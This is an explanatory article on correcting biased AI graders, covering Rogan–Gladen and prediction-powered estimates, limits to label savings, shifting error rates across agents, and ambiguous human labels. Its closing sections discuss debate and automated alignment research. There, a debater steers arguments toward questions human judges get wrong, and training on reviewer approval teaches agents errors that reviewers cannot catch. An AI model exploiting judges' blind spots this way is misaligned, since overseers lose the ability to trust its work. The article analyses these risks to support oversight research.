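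The Rogan–Gladen correction has an advantage over prediction-powered inference when the checked items are not a random sample. Suppose the evaluator has labels for 200 good outputs and 200 bad ones. The grader fails 10 of the good ones and passes 60 of the bad ones, so the average correction is −12.5 points. Prediction-powered inference would estimate that 57.5% of all outputs deserve to pass, which is four points too low. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is still 61.5%, because the grader's error rates on good and bad outputs are the same as before. This estimate relies on those rates being the same in the checked set as among all outputs, an assumption the evaluator can avoid by drawing a fresh random sample.

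### How many labels a grader can save

The value of an AI grader depends on the correlation ρ between its verdicts and the labels. With unlimited grades and the best weight, n labels are as informative as

n / (1 − ρ²)

labels without the grader. In the example, ρ² is 0.476, so 400 labels do the work of about 760. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the equivalent rule of thumb that the number of labels required falls roughly in proportion to ρ².

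A grader can agree with experts most of the time even if its verdicts are uncorrelated with theirs. If 95% of outputs deserve to pass, a grader that passes a random 95% will agree with the experts 90.5% of the time. It has no bias, but its verdicts are unrelated to quality, so they don't reduce the number of expert labels needed. A grader with high agreement can also have a large bias. If it agrees with experts 85% of the time and all its errors go the same way, its pass rate will be 15 percentage points too high or too low.

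Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that an AI grader can at most halve the number of labels needed if it is no better at grading than the evaluated model is at its task. The result holds when the grader's rate of agreement with the labels is at least 50% and no higher than the share of outputs that deserve to pass. ρ² is then at most one half.

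To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and the grader agrees with the labels on 900 of the answers. The grader then makes 100 errors, as many as the model. If it catches 80 of the model's 100 wrong answers, it misses 20, so its other 80 errors must be false alarms. Half of the answers it fails are then actually right. This holds however many wrong answers it catches, because the misses and false alarms always add up to 100. Even a grader that caught all 100 would raise 100 false alarms, and ρ² would be 0.44. A thousand labels combined with the grader's scores would then give the same precision as 1,800 labels alone.

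The theorem covers pass-or-fail scores, labels for randomly chosen items, and methods that are unbiased whatever the grader's error rates. Dorner and colleagues also prove a similar limit for prediction-powered inference when the grader gives probabilities instead of verdicts. If the grader makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 2/ε, so a grader that makes a tenth as many mistakes could in principle multiply the value of each label by up to 20. A grader can be this much more accurate than the model when checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

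In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, pass-or-fail verdicts never doubled the value of the labels, except when leading models graded the far weaker Llama 2 7B. The gain was often much smaller, even when the grader was somewhat better than the model it graded. Selecting the items to label by a better method than random sampling may help, but in these experiments it rarely overcame the twofold limit.

### Methods that accept a little bias

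An evaluator can get a more accurate estimate by accepting a small bias in exchange for less random error. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses constrained maximum likelihood, which searches for the values of T, α and β that make the checked sample and the much larger set of unchecked verdicts most probable together. Without constraints, this method is about as precise as weighted prediction-powered inference when there is plenty of data.

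The constraints limit the grader's estimated error rates to plausible ranges, which the researchers calculate from the checked sample. In the example with 400 labels, where the grader passed 46 of 154 bad outputs, the method would allow only false-pass rates between about 26% and 34%. This prevents the unchecked verdicts from shifting the estimate towards error rates that fit the totals but conflict with the labels.

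On two datasets of toxic or unsafe text, the constraints reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best unconstrained methods. Getting the same improvement without the constraints would take roughly 10% more labels. Grouping items by the grader's confidence and estimating error rates separately for each group reduced the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. More labels reduce random error, but not the bias caused by constraints that exclude the true error rates. There is a proof of this for fixed error rates, but the theory does not cover ranges calculated from the same labels that the method then reuses.

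Labels for older AI systems can also help to evaluate new ones. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students, then had the same models grade all the feedback. People had judged all the feedback written by six of the models. The AI graders typically passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. All 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid feedback, so no vote among them could have caught it.

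The researchers therefore fitted a regression in which the expected pass rate that grader j gives system i is

Pᵢⱼ = Tᵢ(1 − βⱼ) + (1 − Tᵢ)αⱼ.

This is the Rogan–Gladen equation for every combination of system and grader. The regression finds the values that best fit all 196 observed pass rates, with penalties for departing from the known results of the labelled systems. The largest error averaged 15.8 percentage points with no labelled systems and 1.2 points with five, compared with 2.8 for the best voting rule, which rejected feedback if at least four graders objected.

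These results are less impressive than they look. Each fit used five of the six labelled systems and left one for testing, so the average error of 1.2 points comes from only six tests. The systems were also similar, with five of them producing between 92.8% and 95.4% valid feedback. Guessing that each system would match the average of the other five would have given an average error of only 2.3 points. The checked sample was also fairly large, since the six systems had produced nearly 6,000 pieces of feedback and labelling five of the six sets took about 200 hours.

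### Carrying a correction to new material

Jain and colleagues assume that a grader's error rates are the same for every system. If so, the evaluator can correct the scores of new systems without any new labels. The assumption may fail if one system's mistakes are harder to spot or its style is less familiar to the grader.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, study this problem for AI agents, which complete tasks through a series of actions. They derive the error that remains when an evaluator measures a grader's error rates on one set of records and applies them to another agent. If the measured rates are α₀ and β₀ and the actual rates for the new agent are α and β, the corrected success rate is wrong by

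[(1 − T)(α − α₀) − T(β − β₀)] / (1 − α₀ − β₀).

Suppose the grader from the earlier example fails 30% of a new agent's successes instead of 5%, perhaps because its records are longer. If the agent really succeeds 61.5% of the time, the grader passes 54.6% of its attempts. The old correction lowers this to 37.9%, so the estimate is 24 points too low instead of 7.

Changes this large can occur in practice. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three AI graders on AgentRewardBench, a collection of expert-labelled records from agents that use websites. The graders recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of the records, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Longer records may also differ in other ways, so length may not be the cause. When the analysts used error rates measured on all the other agents to correct each agent's success rate, the corrected rates were wrong by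 +10 to −19 points.

In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, carrying over the error rates produced biases of up to 24.5 points and never gave the correct ranking in 250 attempts. Measuring separate error rates for different kinds of record helps only if the labels cover every kind. With 48 kinds, 600 labels provided enough examples of both success and failure for only 21% of the new agents' records, and 4,800 labels did so for about 80%.

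Random checks of each new agent worked much better, keeping the bias below 0.3 points. The method predicts whether each attempt succeeded, then uses the checked attempts to correct the predictions. If every attempt has a one in ten chance of being checked, each correction counts ten times. The resulting estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, as in prediction-powered inference. The evaluator can also check the most uncertain attempts more often, as long as every attempt has a known chance of selection.

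This requires separate labels for each agent, so the limit on label savings applies again. Evaluators may also be tempted to keep checking until the result looks decisive. In simulations where the evaluator looked at an ordinary 95% interval after every attempt, the interval contained the true success rate at every look in only 53.5% of runs. Intervals designed for repeated looks did so in 99.5% of runs, but were wider.

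Small differences in the grader's error rates between systems matter most when the systems are nearly tied. Suppose 60% of each system's outputs are good, but the grader's false-pass rate is 30% for system A and 33% for system B. If the evaluator assumes 30% for both, B will appear almost two percentage points better. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators justify any use of shared error rates and report how much the rates differ between systems.

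### When the reference labels are wrong or not unique

These corrections adjust a grader's average to match that of the people who supply the labels. If those people's pass rate is five percentage points too high, the corrected pass rate will be too, however many labels they supply.

Some items also have more than one reasonable label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between asking raters to pick one label and asking them to select every label they consider reasonable. Picking one can hide that the rater also found another label reasonable.

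For example, suppose that 30 of 100 comments are clearly toxic, 30 are clearly harmless, and 40 could reasonably receive either label. Human raters, who must pick one label, call all 40 harmless. Grader A gets every clear case right but calls the 40 ambiguous comments toxic, so it agrees with the raters 60% of the time. Grader B gets 15 clear cases wrong but calls the ambiguous comments harmless, so it agrees 85% of the time. An evaluator who went by agreement would choose B, even though every label A gave was reasonable.

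Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial AI models as graders of toxicity. The usual validation methods selected a grader that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable labels per item. They point out that prediction-powered inference also relies on a single label per item. In the example, it would correct grader A's estimate from 70% toxic to 30%, although the share could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, depending on how people treat the ambiguous comments.

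Combining several people's ratings into one label can also make AI graders look better than people. Suppose each person's rating is the true quality plus random error, and that the error varies as much as the quality does. Two people's ratings will then have a correlation of 0.50. An AI grader with the same amount of random error will have a correlation of 0.65 with the average of six people, because averaging removes much of the people's random error. The AI grader therefore seems better than a person, although it is equally accurate. To compare them fairly, we should measure one person's correlation with the average of the others, which is also about 0.65.

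*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reports this fairer comparison for three software tasks: summarising code, describing changes to it and judging how readable it is. The best AI graders from the original studies all did worse overall than a person did when compared with the rest of the panel. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better.

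AI graders' apparent advantage was greatest on items that people disagreed about. On descriptions of code changes, the fairer comparison reduced GPT-4's advantage. Selecting items because a group of people disagreed about them lowers the measured agreement within the group, but not necessarily the group's agreement with an outsider. When He and colleagues put a person in the AI grader's place on disputed code summaries, that person gained a similar advantage over the panel. More than a third of the items had some disagreement on every criterion they studied, so the choice of reference label can affect much of a benchmark.

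### Checking AI systems on questions people get wrong

Reference labels become harder to trust when AI systems work on problems that people can't reliably judge. One proposed solution is debate, in which two AI systems argue about a claim and a person judges the result. The debaters break a large question into smaller ones, and the person answers only a few of those. But if human judges make systematic errors, a debater could win by steering the argument towards questions that judges get wrong.

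In 2025, Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, suggested designing debates to tolerate such errors. The proposal assumes that people answer at most a share ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. Formally, if μ is a probability distribution over questions x, then

Pr[the human answer to x is wrong] ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ.

In the debate, Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may choose any set of questions that makes up at most a share ε of all questions under μ, and replace the human answers to them with any answers he likes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors in any such set.

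Suppose Alice has three arguments for a claim, any one of which would prove it. Each relies on human answers to a different 1% of questions. If ε is 2%, Bob can overturn two of the arguments, but the third still proves the claim. If Alice has only one argument, Bob can overturn it and win, even if the human answers behind it were right. The rule therefore protects against false claims but also rejects some true ones.

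Bob can't list every question he would reject, because there are too many. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking it about each question as it arises. The organisers can test the copy on a random sample of questions to check that it rejects no more than a share ε. It is less clear whether the rule still works when the debaters have limited abilities, partly because the copy would have to plan its rejections in advance.

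The computer scientist Wei Dai objected that experiments can't establish ε when there are no correct answers to compare with people's answers. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give more accurate answers, which would provide some evidence about ε if μ is also known. Developers could also raise ε until the debates stop producing useful work, then lower it slightly, though Irving acknowledged that this is not ideal.

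Both replies leave much of the objection unanswered. Comparing ordinary answers with those of a better-resourced team reveals errors that extra effort corrects, but not errors the better team also makes. The voter-knowledge method likewise misses mistakes that informed and uninformed people share. Tuning ε by results shows how many errors a useful debate can tolerate, which may be fewer than people make.

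Dai also questioned whether Alice could prove difficult claims. The questions relevant to one claim may be a tiny share of all possible questions. Bob could then replace the human answers to all of them without exceeding ε, and Alice would lose unless she could prove the claim without human help.

The questions that μ covers also matter. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but skilled debaters could choose most of their questions from that 1%. The low error rate on ordinary questions would then be a poor guide to the error rate in the debate, just as a grader's error rates on short records are a poor guide to those on long ones. Developers could instead define μ by the questions that trained debaters ask, which they can observe, but they would still have to assume that people answer most of those questions correctly.

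The AI Security Institute paper *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, 2026) argues that undetected systematic errors could make AI systems look safe when they are not. It considers a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on making their successors safe. Much of this research requires judgements that people make badly, such as how much an honesty test reveals about a system's behaviour in situations too dangerous to test. If people approve flawed work, training on their approval will teach the agents to repeat the flaws.

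Training can also make the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose 100 of 1,000 research reports contain a serious error, and reviewers catch the error in 80 of them. If training eliminates exactly the errors that reviewers catch, the true error rate falls from 10% to 2%, but the rate measured in a checked sample falls from 8% to zero. Correcting for the old detection rate of 80% wouldn't help, because zero divided by 0.8 is still zero.

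Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons why reviewers may miss AI errors. Agents make mistakes that people rarely would, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Some arguments may be too complex for people to follow. Agents with the same training may make the same mistakes, which makes it easy to overestimate the strength of their combined evidence.

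Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with future systems, and note that many of the errors current models make in research are still fairly easy to catch. In most sciences, later experiments would eventually expose the others. But they argue that in safety research, a wrong assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake. They see two possible solutions: training agents on tasks that people can check and predicting how well they will do on the rest, or using methods such as debate to make difficult work easier to check. However, they warn that existing debate methods have no good way to combine evidence that may share the same error.
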